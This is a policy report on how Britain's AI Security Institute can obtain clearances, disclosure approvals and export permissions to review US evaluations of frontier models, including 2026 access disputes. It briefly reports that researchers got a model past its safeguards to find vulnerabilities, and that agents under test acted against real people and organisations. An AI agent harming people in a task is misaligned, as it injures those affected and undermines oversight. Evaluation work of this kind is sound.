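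The evaluator with a valid SC would arrive on the Tuesday of the fifth week, one day before the model's release. One public holiday would delay her arrival until the day of release. She could read the results, but AISI would have almost no time to act on them.

An emergency request is faster but hard to qualify for. DCSA requires a US contractor's emergency visit to relate to a government-approved contract, an international agreement or an announced request for proposals. Missing the visit must also risk serious harm to that work or the loss of a contract. The foreign site or the US agency has to explain in a signed letter why the visit cannot wait.

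The defence handbook applies much the same test to emergency visits in general, so AISI would have to persuade American officials, preferably before day 0, that its 2024 memorandum with the US institute counts as an agreement.

AISI would do better to have the embassy request recurring visits before any model arrives. Under the handbook, one approval can cover repeated visits for up to about a year if the visits support an approved agreement and officials have already decided what information to release. AISI could ask for access to the five tasks and to the results of every model tested on them.

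With that approval in place, the same review might go like this:

- **Day 0:** The developer gives the model to the US government.
- **Day 7:** American staff finish running the tasks, and the embassy tells the contact officer that the evaluator is coming.
- **Day 10:** She arrives and reads the results.
- **Day 14:** She returns to London with whatever findings the Americans have agreed she may report.
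- **Day 30:** The developer releases the model to trusted partners.

AISI would have 16 days to run more of its own tests or raise a problem with the developer. But if the National Security Agency added a different kind of test during the year, the embassy might have to file a new request, because the handbook allows changes only to dates and names.

The 30-day deadline is also American, and AISI may have more or less time with the model. If AISI gets the model on day 0, it can spend the first week on its own tests and use the visit to compare results. If it must wait until the American review ends, the evaluator may be reading about a model that her colleagues have not yet seen.

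### When remote access is enough

Evaluators can avoid the visit process for most unclassified work. A developer can give AISI access to its model in London and give US CAISI access separately. For example, Microsoft has agreements with both institutes, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The two teams can then discuss their results by video call, if the developer's contracts and export controls allow it.

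Whether a reviewer needs a sponsor can depend on whose computers she uses, because the Commerce Department's rules cover "logical access" to its systems as well as physical access to its buildings. If the Canadian engineer logged on to a US CAISI server from her desk in London, she could need a sponsor just as if she had flown to Washington. The Commerce rules would not ordinarily apply if she used AISI's or the developer's systems instead.

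Remote access over an ordinary network cannot be used for the five classified tasks. If US CAISI does more of its testing in classified environments, more of the American evidence could become hard to reach this way.

But the evaluator may still be able to stay in London. If the US government approves the results for release, it can send them through official channels to an approved room there. She would not need a visit request, and AISI could keep a copy. However, she would lose the chance to question the people who ran the tests, which may be what she most needs if the results are surprising.

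### Common failures

Most failures in this process come from ordinary paperwork, and many show up too late to start again.

| What goes wrong | How it shows | How to avoid or fix it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI asks for vetting in case a classified test comes up | British officials refuse to start | Obtain official confirmation that the person needs classified access |
| The sponsor asks for DV when the material is only SECRET | British officials reject the request as too high | Ask for SC |
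| The sponsor asks for SC when some of the material is TOP SECRET | The host withholds part of the evidence | Ask about levels and compartments before choosing a reviewer |
| The applicant leaves the British vetting form unfinished for 30 days | The system deletes it | Set aside time for the form as soon as the link arrives |
| A US contractor has only an interim clearance | DCSA rejects the request, because foreign governments do not recognise interim clearances | Send someone with a final clearance |
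| A visitor's details do not match the clearance database | DCSA removes the visitor's name from the request | Check every entry before filing |
| An assurance or visit approval has lapsed | The host cannot confirm the visitor's access or the company's clearance | Keep a list of expiry dates and renew early |

British officials can also refuse to vet someone because of how the request reaches them. Under the 2021 guidance, a foreign security or contracting authority must submit the forms for some international contracts, and officials do not accept any that the applicant or a contractor has filled in. An evaluator probably can't speed up her clearance by emailing the UK National Security Authority herself.

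One missing approval can limit what a team of mixed nationality may discuss, even when every form is correct. Suppose AISI sends the British evaluator, her dual British-French colleague, and the Canadian engineer to Washington together. The Americans approve the first two for SECRET but do not answer about the engineer in time. If all three attend the same meeting, the host can discuss only unclassified material, because the engineer has not been approved to hear anything more.

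The handbook advises organisers of classified conferences to keep classified and unclassified presentations apart as far as they can, so that more foreigners can attend. That would also help here. All three could spend the morning on the 55 unclassified tasks. In the afternoon, the engineer could go through the model's public test results with an American colleague while the other two read the classified ones.

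## Getting permission to share the evidence with an ally

After the US decides to trust a British evaluator by accepting her clearance, it must still decide whether Britain may have the evidence. The two best-known disputes of 2026 over foreign access to American models were both about this second decision. In June, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners everywhere from two of Anthropic's models. In September, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them.

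The permission AISI needs depends on the evidence. Classified evidence needs a foreign disclosure decision, and an unclassified model may need an export licence. Even when the law requires neither, the US government can ask a developer to wait before sharing.

### Who decides in the United States

American officials use one set of disclosure rules for military information and another for intelligence, so AISI should find out early which agency wrote the five SECRET hacking tasks and what it based them on.

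The National Disclosure Policy covers classified military information, meaning information that the defence department or its agencies produced or control. The National Security Agency belongs to that department, so the policy probably covers tasks its staff invented. The Department of the Army's *Foreign Disclosure and Contacts with Foreign Representatives* (2015) shows how one service applies the policy. A disclosure must demonstrably further US interests, an authorised disclosure official must approve it, and the recipient country must be eligible for the information.

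The policy sorts military information into eight categories, including equipment, applied research and military intelligence, and sets the highest classification level the Army may disclose in each. Anything above that level needs an exception from the National Disclosure Policy Committee, the defence secretary or the deputy secretary. The committee does not grant exceptions to accommodate liaison or exchange officers. AISI therefore could not justify more access by placing a researcher in an American team.

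Below the ceiling, officials still decide case by case. As the Department of the Army applies the policy, a disclosure has to meet five criteria:

- **Political:** Does the country support US foreign policy? Would the disclosure set an unfavourable precedent? Could the item reach terrorists?
- **Military:** What would the disclosure do for the recipient's own capabilities? Could the recipient reverse-engineer the technology?
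- **Security:** Has the recipient government promised to protect the information?
- **Benefit:** Will the US gain at least as much as the information is worth?
- **Scope:** Does the disclosure include only what its purpose requires?

A security agreement between the governments satisfies the security criterion, so the 1961 agreement should be enough for AISI to meet it. The other four criteria mostly concern Britain, the information and what the US would gain, rather than the evaluator. Officials must consider whether losing an advanced technology would be an unreasonable risk "regardless of the intended recipient". If hackers could learn from a leak of the five tasks which techniques the US can detect, officials could refuse to share the tasks even with an ally they trust completely.

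The Army also has a rule against creating a "false impression". Until a disclosure official has approved a release, Americans may discuss a programme that could lead to it only if everyone understands that the US has promised nothing. An American scientist who tells AISI "we should be able to show you those" has not committed the US to anything, so AISI should not plan a test that depends on the remark.

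Evidence that needs no clearance can still need approval before it is shared with an ally. The Army applies the same case-by-case review to controlled unclassified information with military uses, so AISI could be unable to read an unclassified defence report on a model's hacking skills until an official approves its release.

#### Intelligence and civilian findings

The Army's rules don't cover national intelligence, compartmented intelligence or nuclear weapons information. If the National Security Agency built the five tasks from intercepted messages, the tasks would probably fall under the intelligence rules instead. The Director of National Intelligence sets those rules, chiefly in Intelligence Community Directive 403. An agency may share intelligence with a foreign government if sharing it fits US policy and officials can identify a benefit to the United States. Designated officers in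 each agency decide.

The directive distinguishes "disclosure", showing something to a foreign recipient, from "release", giving them a copy to keep. AISI should say which it wants. If its evaluator only needs to read the results in Washington, AISI is asking for less than if it wants a copy in its own secure room, and it may get a faster answer.

It is less clear who would decide whether to share a classified report by US CAISI with an ally, because CAISI is neither a military body nor an intelligence agency. The Commerce Department would presumably decide, together with any agency whose classified material went into the report. If the report relied on the National Security Agency's tasks, Commerce could not release the parts based on them by itself.

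### What the markings mean

American officials often record a disclosure decision on the document itself. These are the markings AISI is most likely to meet.

| Marking | Meaning | What it means for a British evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| NOFORN | Not releasable to foreign nationals | She cannot see it at any clearance level unless the agency that produced it agrees to change that |
| REL TO USA, GBR | Approved for release to the United Kingdom | She can see it if she has the right clearance and a need to know |
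| REL TO USA, FVEY | Approved for release to all Five Eyes countries | The same, and cleared colleagues from the other four governments can see it too |
| ORCON | The originator controls further distribution | Whoever holds it must ask the agency that produced it before passing it on |

The lack of a NOFORN marking does not amount to permission. Someone still has to approve the release.

A single NOFORN paragraph makes the whole document NOFORN. Suppose a ten-page assessment of a model contains nine pages of test results that officials would willingly show Britain, and one NOFORN paragraph on how an agency learned about a hacking technique. AISI should ask for a version without that paragraph, which is a much smaller request than asking the agency to share its sources.

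ORCON restricts Americans as well. If the National Security Agency sends US CAISI an ORCON assessment, US CAISI cannot forward it to AISI, or even to another American agency, without permission. The marking can also appear alongside REL TO. If the agency has released an ORCON report to British intelligence, its permission is still needed before the report goes to AISI. The unpublished 1961 agreement leaves open whether one British department may pass American information to another, but for ORCON material the department must first get permission from the agency that produced it.

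US officials can also put NOFORN on controlled unclassified information. A British evaluator could therefore be barred from reading an unclassified report but allowed to read a SECRET one marked for release to Britain.

### When the evidence belongs to someone else

ORCON is a strict form of originator consent, and Britain applies the same principle to American information. Under the UK government's 2020 guidance, British officials may use an ally's classified information only for the purpose the ally provided it for, unless the originator agrees to another. They also need specific permission to publish an ally's unclassified information or give it to a third party.

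A single report may need consent from several parties. Suppose US officials write a SECRET assessment of a model using:

- results from the National Security Agency's five tasks;
- the developer's confidential notes on its safeguards;
- intelligence about a hacking group that came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

The National Security Agency can approve the release of its own results. If the developer shared its notes on the condition that they stay within the US government, it also has to agree to their release. The Americans might also have to ask GCHQ before showing AISI a paragraph of Britain's own intelligence, since GCHQ may have provided it for a different purpose.

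Any of the three could delay the whole report. Writing it in separate parts from the start would be quicker, because AISI could read the test results while the developer's lawyers are still considering the notes. AISI can also ask the developer for the notes directly under its own contract, and then no government has to release them.

### Britain's five conditions for sharing its own material

British officials face a similar decision when an American evaluator wants to see British classified material. The UK government permits them to provide it only if all five of these conditions hold:

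1. There is a demonstrable business requirement to provide it.
2. The intended recipient has a clear need to know.
3. The originator has already consented.
4. The foreign partner is able and willing to protect it.
5. The two sides have agreed appropriate security arrangements.

Suppose a US CAISI evaluator has used AISI's 15 private hacking tasks and now wants the classified intelligence on the hackers those tasks imitate. AISI would have to explain why she needs it, perhaps because she can't tell whether real attackers use a model's unusual method. If the intelligence came from GCHQ, AISI could not consent on GCHQ's behalf. An assurance about her clearance would help with the last two conditions but not the first three.

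Even when the conditions are met, British officials can refuse to share if they conclude that the risk outweighs the benefit, because the guidance requires them to decide "on a risk management basis". Unlike the Army's criteria, the British list does not mention foreign policy, although ministers could take it into account. A contractor that holds British classified material usually needs approval from the responsible department before sending it abroad.

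AISI would also have to mark the document correctly. British SECRET and TOP SECRET material needs a "UK" prefix before it goes to an ally. AISI can add a line stating its conditions for release, such as limiting the intelligence to named US CAISI staff working on one evaluation. Without that line, an American official who finds the document a year later may not know that AISI meant it only for those staff.

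### Export controls on unclassified models

The disclosure rules above do not normally apply to a company's unreleased model, but export controls can, even if the model never leaves the United States. US law treats giving a foreigner access to the model within the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

A clearance does not remove the need for a licence. If a US licence requirement for a model covers Britain, the developer must get a licence before letting a British evaluator with Developed Vetting use the model, even in an office in Washington. The developer may let an American student in the same office use it without one.

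The US government can impose a licence requirement very quickly. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department tell a company, in an unpublished "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

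#### The June 2026 action against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. AISI, the US government and several private organisations had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

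On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this posed little danger, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company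 tested could write the same code.

Reuters obtained the Commerce Department's letter. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) summarises the Reuters account, which says the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. This explains why the US wanted to keep the models from some foreigners, but not why the order covered British people. The public accounts do not mention an exception for allied governments or people with clearances.

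On 12 June, an AISI researcher who had spent May attacking Fable's safeguards would therefore have lost any access she still had, even though nothing about her had changed.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Just Security describes the order's breadth as unprecedented and considers an "is informed" letter its most likely legal basis. That authority has been used before in cases involving particular buyers, but here it seems to have covered every non-American in the world.

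The restrictions ended in stages:

- **26 June:** The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored access to the models.

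The US government continued to influence who got Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to its other partners, including foreign ones. It also promised the US government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It made no similar promise to Britain in that announcement.

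The US also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By mid-July, the government was deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted-access programmes, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on CNBC's reporting. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. A foreign institute could therefore need the White House's approval in practice, even for a model that no export rule covered.

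### The hold on British testing

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times broke the story, and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic had said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to add foreign partners as quickly as possible. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

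AISI still had access to at least one American model, OpenAI's Astra, which it tested in the same week. OpenAI rated Astra as having a "critical" level of hacking capability. In response to the news about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said that AISI still worked closely with companies including Anthropic.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from AISI until US testing was done. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover these models.

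A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless the Americans had already finished with it. The White House may have only recently begun to apply the policy to Britain.

The White House had withdrawn the request by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) carried Reuters' summary of that report. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which also drew on the Telegraph, reported that the change followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The reversal applied to Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

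The hold may have lasted longer than the 17 days between those two reports. Politico reported the request on 24 September, but the public accounts do not establish when the White House made it. If Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI because of the same request, as Butcher suggests, the hold had begun by 1 September and lasted about 40 days, longer than the 30-day window in the June executive order.

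The Straits Times reported that the reversal gave American developers more freedom to cooperate with Britain, but the two governments still disagreed about how tightly to regulate AI. According to Butcher, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had pledged to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards, while President Trump argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

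No public document appears to set out the terms of the October reversal. AISI should therefore assume that another request could interrupt its access at short notice.

### Whether the US should go first

The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. The senior official who spoke to Politico gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies."

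The argument for this is serious. A model that can find unknown flaws in software could help an attacker break into a bank or a power company, and the US government may want to find and fix the worst flaws before more people can use the model. Testers often get versions with the safeguards off, which would be the most useful to steal. Every additional institute with access is another place where a password could leak. AISI's record also gave the Americans some cause for caution. Agents it was testing in 2026 had acted against real people and organisations, although the public reports do not connect that incident to the request.

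AISI's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. That is a reason to keep few copies, but it also means that withholding a model from AISI would not keep it safe. If a hostile state may steal a model, Britain has more reason to find out early what the model can do.

Britain's case is first that its banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same software as American ones. If a model can break that software, the British organisations are exposed as soon as someone misuses the model, wherever the developer is based. A government that first sees the model at release has no head start on attackers. The earlier Claude Mythos had already led to crisis meetings of finance ministers and central bankers, so Britain could hardly treat such models as an American domestic matter.

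British testing also helps the United States. AISI has given OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards, and it has private hacking tasks that the American institute lacks. If AISI finds a flaw before release, the developer can fix it for every customer, including the US government. If AISI has to wait until the Americans have finished, its findings may come too late to change the product.

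AISI does not have to slow the Americans down either. It gets its own access from the developer and uses its own staff, so both governments can test a model at the same time. They have done this since 2024, including in the weeks before Fable 5's launch. Waiting would make sense if US officials needed a few days to repair a particular system, but a delay with no published end date is harder to justify, because AISI cannot plan around it and nobody outside the US government can tell whether the repairs are finished.

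The American argument is strongest for Mythos 5.1, which was powerful, lightly safeguarded and available to few people. It is much weaker for models already on general release. Anyone in London could presumably buy access to Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so keeping it from AISI did little to hide its ordinary abilities. The hold could still stop AISI from testing a version without safeguards, which was the version Britain most needed to understand.

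The British case for testing at the same time seems stronger, provided AISI's security is good enough for the versions it receives. The US could address concerns about security by setting conditions for AISI's computers instead of making AISI wait.

### Whether clearances played a part

None of the public accounts of the June order, the September request or the October reversal suggests that clearances played a part. The June order was based on nationality and cut off even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The September request concerned which government should go first, and the officials who explained it did not complain about British vetting.

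The treatment of other testers supports the same conclusion. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 before release while AISI could not. METR (2026) describes ten business days of access under an unpaid agreement, along with test scores and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff, but does not mention clearances.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model limits direct access to "vetted individuals and organizations". "Vetted" here means that they have joined the company's trusted access programmes, not that they hold SC, DV or an American clearance. An AISI researcher with DV would therefore not qualify automatically, and an American company might qualify without any cleared employees.

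The way the hold ended is probably the best evidence. Access came back after a minister lobbied the White House, with no reported change to anyone's vetting. The 17 days between the two reports would not normally have been enough to complete even one new SC clearance.

Officials may still have worried privately about who works at AISI, which hires people of almost any nationality. The White House has not published its framework for early access, and officials do not always give all their reasons. But if who works at AISI had been their main objection, they could have asked it to limit access to British citizens with DV, and nobody has reported such a request.

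### Telling one kind of refusal from another

When AISI cannot get a piece of evidence, it should ask the holder which rule or decision prevents sharing, and whether the same rule or decision would block a different British evaluator. The replies usually reveal one of these problems.

- **Clearance:** The Americans would show the evidence to one of her colleagues. They may have no assurance about her, or her clearance may be too low. AISI can correct the paperwork or send someone else.

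- **Disclosure:** Cleared Americans can see the evidence, but nobody at AISI can, even with DV. The document may say NOFORN, or have a REL TO list that leaves out Britain. AISI should ask the agency that produced it for a disclosure decision, or for a version without the restricted parts.

- **Originator consent:** The holder is willing to share but says that the information came from someone else. Look for an ORCON marking or a clause in a developer's contract. AISI should go to the originator, since more pressure on the holder will not help.

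- **Export control:** The model is unclassified, and the developer wants to know the evaluator's citizenship and location, not her clearance. An American without any clearance could use it. The developer needs a licence, or the Commerce Department has to lift the requirement.

- **Policy:** The answer is "not yet", it applies to the whole institute, and nobody can name a law that forbids access. Private American testers may already have the model. AISI's security staff cannot fix this, so it should go to ministers or senior officials straight away.

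- **More than one problem:** The reason changes after AISI fixes the first one. For example, the Americans accept an evaluator's DV and then discover that the report is NOFORN. AISI can save weeks by asking about clearance, disclosure, originator consent and export controls in the same message.

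## Bringing in Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Clearances are probably the easiest part of adding Canada, Australia or New Zealand to a British and American review, because all three have levels that roughly match Britain's SC and DV. Getting permission to share the evidence is harder. If the US releases a report to Britain, AISI still cannot show it to Canada or Australia without US permission. Most of the published security agreements cover defence ministries and contractors, so they are also a poor fit for the AI institutes, which are civilian.

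### Clearance levels in the three countries

The table matches clearance levels by the information they give access to. These working matches are not formal equivalences, and a government that receives an assurance can ask for more.

| Country and level | Nearest US level | Nearest UK level | Who does the vetting | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Secret and Enhanced Secret | Secret | SC | Employing department, with an intelligence service assessment | Not required |
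| Canada: Top Secret | Top Secret | DV | As for Secret | Canadian |
| Canada: Enhanced Top Secret | Top Secret, with a polygraph | DV | As for Secret | Canadian |
| Australia: Negative Vetting 1 | Secret | SC | AGSVA | Australian |
| Australia: Negative Vetting 2 | Top Secret | DV, without codeword material | AGSVA | Australian |
| Australia: Positive Vetting (being replaced) | Top Secret, with access to some compartments | DV | AGSVA and some other agencies | Australian |
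| Australia: TOP SECRET-Privileged Access | As for Positive Vetting | DV | ASIO | Australian |
| New Zealand: Secret | Secret | SC | New Zealand Security Intelligence Service | Citizen or resident |
| New Zealand: Top Secret | Top Secret | DV | As for Secret | Citizen or resident |
| New Zealand: Top Secret Special | Top Secret, with access to compartments | DV | As for Secret | Citizen or resident |

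#### Canada

Canada changed its rules in January 2025, when the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Security Screening* (2025) took effect. A Secret clearance lasts ten years and a Top Secret clearance lasts five, which is two years less than the UK's DV. For both, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service assesses whether the person might threaten the country's security.

Canada grants new Top Secret clearances only to its citizens. According to *Is your security clearance up to date?* (2026), from Canada's Department of National Defence, non-citizens who already hold one can keep it until it expires or until January 2030, whichever comes first. Until then, AISI could encounter, for example, a French citizen with a valid Canadian Top Secret clearance. Canada may be willing to show this person its files, but Britain and the US could still object to sharing theirs.

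The directive also has a "Site Access clearance", which involves an intelligence service assessment and lasts ten years. It lets someone walk unescorted through areas that hold classified papers, but gives no access to the information in those papers. A contractor who truthfully tells AISI that he has a Canadian clearance may have only a Site Access clearance.

Enhanced Top Secret is the only Canadian level with a routine polygraph, although Canada can also require a polygraph when an international information-sharing agreement calls for it. A Canadian evaluator at that level may satisfy an American agency's polygraph rule more easily than a British evaluator with DV, but would still need separate approval for any compartment. For signals intelligence, the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's counterpart to GCHQ, sets the criteria and keeps the list of approved people.

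Suppose the Canadian engineer at AISI held a Secret clearance in a Canadian government job before she moved to London. Under the directive, her department had to deactivate the clearance when she left, and can reactivate it only if she returns within a year and before it expires. Canada may therefore be unable to vouch for her even if her certificate is valid for several more years. The department would not have had to deactivate the clearance if she had taken authorised leave of up to a year instead of resigning. AISI should consider this before choosing between hiring a cleared Canadian and borrowing one.

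#### Australia

The Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA) handles most Australian clearances. Applicants must be Australian citizens, and the sponsoring organisation must confirm this before requesting a clearance (AGSVA, 2025). The lowest level, Baseline, covers material up to PROTECTED, an Australian classification below SECRET, so it does not allow a reviewer to read a SECRET report on a model.

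Negative Vetting 1 is the usual match for SC; "negative" does not mean that the person failed the vetting. According to AGSVA's *Security clearance definitions*, the clearance also permits temporary access to TOP SECRET material in certain circumstances. AISI should not assume that this temporary access covers British or American files, since Britain's exception for supervised reading does not extend to allied material.

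Australia is replacing its highest clearance, Positive Vetting, with TOP SECRET-Privileged Access. Agencies used to run Positive Vetting in their own ways, which made it slower for staff to move between them. Defence Connect's *Australia overhauls top-level security clearances* describes the new system as a single national authority operated by the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service. The Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA) still handles Negative Vetting. An AGSVA official quoted in Joseph's *Changes to top secret security clearances* expected the new clearance to achieve the same outcome as the old one.

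Under the Australian Government's *Policy amendment*, some agencies may continue to issue Positive Vetting clearances during the transition. An Australian evaluator's older clearance may therefore still be valid, and AISI should ask whether it is instead of insisting on a clearance with the new name.

#### New Zealand

New Zealand's Security Intelligence Service vets candidates and makes a recommendation, but the employing agency decides whether to grant the clearance. New Zealand also has a Confidential clearance, which Britain lacks. Someone who holds only that clearance could not normally read a SECRET finding.

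New Zealand can clear residents who are not citizens, so its assurance that someone is cleared does not establish that person's nationality. AISI should ask about nationality separately before passing the person's name to the US government.

### Which agreements connect the five countries

The UK government's 2020 list of general security agreements includes Bulgaria and Luxembourg but none of the other Five Eyes countries. Britain may still have security agreements with the missing countries, since the list omits its 1961 agreement with the United States. Britain's published links with Canada and Australia appear in Ministry of Defence notices to its suppliers.

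| Countries | Published link | Does it clearly cover civilian AI institutes? |
|---|---|---|
| UK and Canada | Industrial Security Arrangement, 2016 | No; it is between governments, but concerns industrial security |
| UK and Australia | Defence security arrangement, 2018 | No; it covers defence information and named bodies |
| UK and New Zealand | None on the 2020 list or among the supplier notices | No |
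| US and Canada | Industrial security agreement, 1952 | No |
| US and Australia | Australia lists the US as a security of information partner | Unclear from the list |
| US and New Zealand | Unclear | Unclear |
| Australia and New Zealand | Australia lists New Zealand as a security of information partner | Unclear from the list |

#### Canada's link with Britain

Britain and Canada signed their Industrial Security Arrangement on 7 September 2016. It covers classified and protected information passing between the two governments' authorities and their suppliers, according to *Arrangements for the Handling and Transmission of Classified and Protected Information* (2023), a UK Ministry of Defence notice about a frigate programme. The ministry no longer includes that notice in its current list, but it still lists a general notice on the Canadian arrangement from 2020.

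The arrangement might help if AISI hired a Canadian testing company. It is less clear that AISI could use it to send a classified finding to Canadian officials, because the Canadian office that negotiates such arrangements does so for information "provided to contractors", according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Chapter 9*.

The rules on visits have a similar gap. Under the Canadian directive, National Defence handles visit requests for military personnel, and the procurement department handles visits that involve private companies or their staff. A civilian government scientist who wants to visit AISI falls into neither category, so her institute would have to find out which office can send the request.

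Even unclassified reports may need handling instructions. The frigate notice records that Britain's OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE marking had no Canadian equivalent, so the two governments relied on contract terms and handling instructions. If AISI sends Canada an OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE report on a model's safeguards, it should state on the report who may read it and how to store it.

#### Australia's link with Britain

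The 2018 arrangement is between the UK and Australian defence ministries. In March 2024 they widened it to include the Australian Submarine Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity (UK Ministry of Defence, *UK-Australia Arrangements for the Handling and Transmission of Defence Classified Information*, 2024). Neither Australia's AI institute nor AISI is included.

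The Signals Directorate may offer a way round this for a hacking evaluation. If British defence officials produced or adopted a classified finding, they could probably send it to the directorate under the arrangement, with the originator's consent. The directorate could then advise the Australian institute, but would need permission to show the institute the finding itself.

Markings are simpler with Australia than with Canada. Under the 2024 notice, Australian suppliers protect British OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE information as Australian OFFICIAL: Sensitive, which requires no clearance. "PROTECTED" can still confuse people, because Australia uses it for a classification that requires at least a Baseline clearance, while Canada uses it for several categories of sensitive but unclassified information.

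A broader agreement, signed in Canberra in March 2024, mentions artificial intelligence only as one of several "leading-edge defence capabilities" on which the UK and Australia cooperate with the US through the AUKUS defence partnership. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's copy, *Agreement for Defence and Security Cooperation* (2025), was marked as not in force, so AISI should check whether the agreement is now in force before relying on it.

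Under the agreement, governments would still need to ask the developer for permission. The agreement relies on the 2018 arrangement to protect classified information, and it authorises the release of material covered by intellectual property rights only after the owner agrees in writing. Even if a defence ministry treated a model's safeguard notes as part of a joint project, the developer could refuse to let them go to Australia.

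#### New Zealand and the links with the US

The UK Ministry of Defence's current list of British supplier notices, *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), was last updated on 2 December 2026 and has no titles that mention New Zealand. New Zealand's clearest published link is with Australia, whose Department of Defence names it as a partner, along with Canada, the UK and the US, in *International Agreements and Arrangements* (2024).

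New Zealand also belongs to the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group, whose members include Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. According to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *International bilateral security instruments*, members use common templates and procedures. A shared visit form would save time, but membership alone does not commit Britain to give New Zealand anything.

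An unpublished agreement may well exist, but one written for intelligence agencies would not necessarily let AISI send a finding to a civilian ministry in New Zealand.

#### What a civilian institute can do

No published agreement clearly lets AISI exchange classified findings with a civilian institute in Canada, Australia or New Zealand. AISI should first ask the UK National Security Authority whether an unpublished or newer agreement allows this.

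If not, the governments may be able to write a short arrangement for one evaluation. Britain requires "appropriate protective security arrangements", not a treaty, to release its own classified information, and British guidance recognises arrangements for particular projects. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security Principles Framework* (2026) also provides for such cases, with separate annexes for release under a security agreement and release outside one. But an arrangement between Britain and Canada could cover only information that those two governments may share, so AISI would still need American consent to share information from Washington.

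### The 1950 rules on sharing with other countries

Britain and the US faced a similar problem after the Second World War, when they were developing weapons together and Britain wanted to share the results with the Commonwealth. The US State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information* contains the rules they worked out, known as the Burns–Templer Agreements after the generals who led the two delegations.

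In August 1948, the US and British military chiefs agreed the basic rule that neither country would pass on the other's information, or joint information, without consent. The agreement counted the Dominions and India as separate nations, so Britain needed US consent to share American or joint information with them.

At meetings in Washington in January 1950, the two countries relaxed the rule, but not equally for everyone:

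- **Canada:** Britain could exchange American and joint information with Canada without asking first, except on the defence of the Western Hemisphere. Canada had to agree to the policy, and the governments had to report which documents they released. A revised text of October 1951 dropped the reports and gave all three countries similar freedom. However, Britain and Canada were to exchange documents written wholly by the US only in exceptional circumstances.
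- **Australia and New Zealand:** Britain could share American or joint information only within projects that both governments had approved for release. It had to tell the recipient that the US had agreed, and report the documents to Washington. Either government could exclude an item from a project at any time.

Before approving a project, officials considered each country's need to know, its standard of security and what it could contribute to the common defence. They also considered the value of maintaining Commonwealth countries' will to resist aggression. A trusted ally could therefore be refused information that its forces had no use for.

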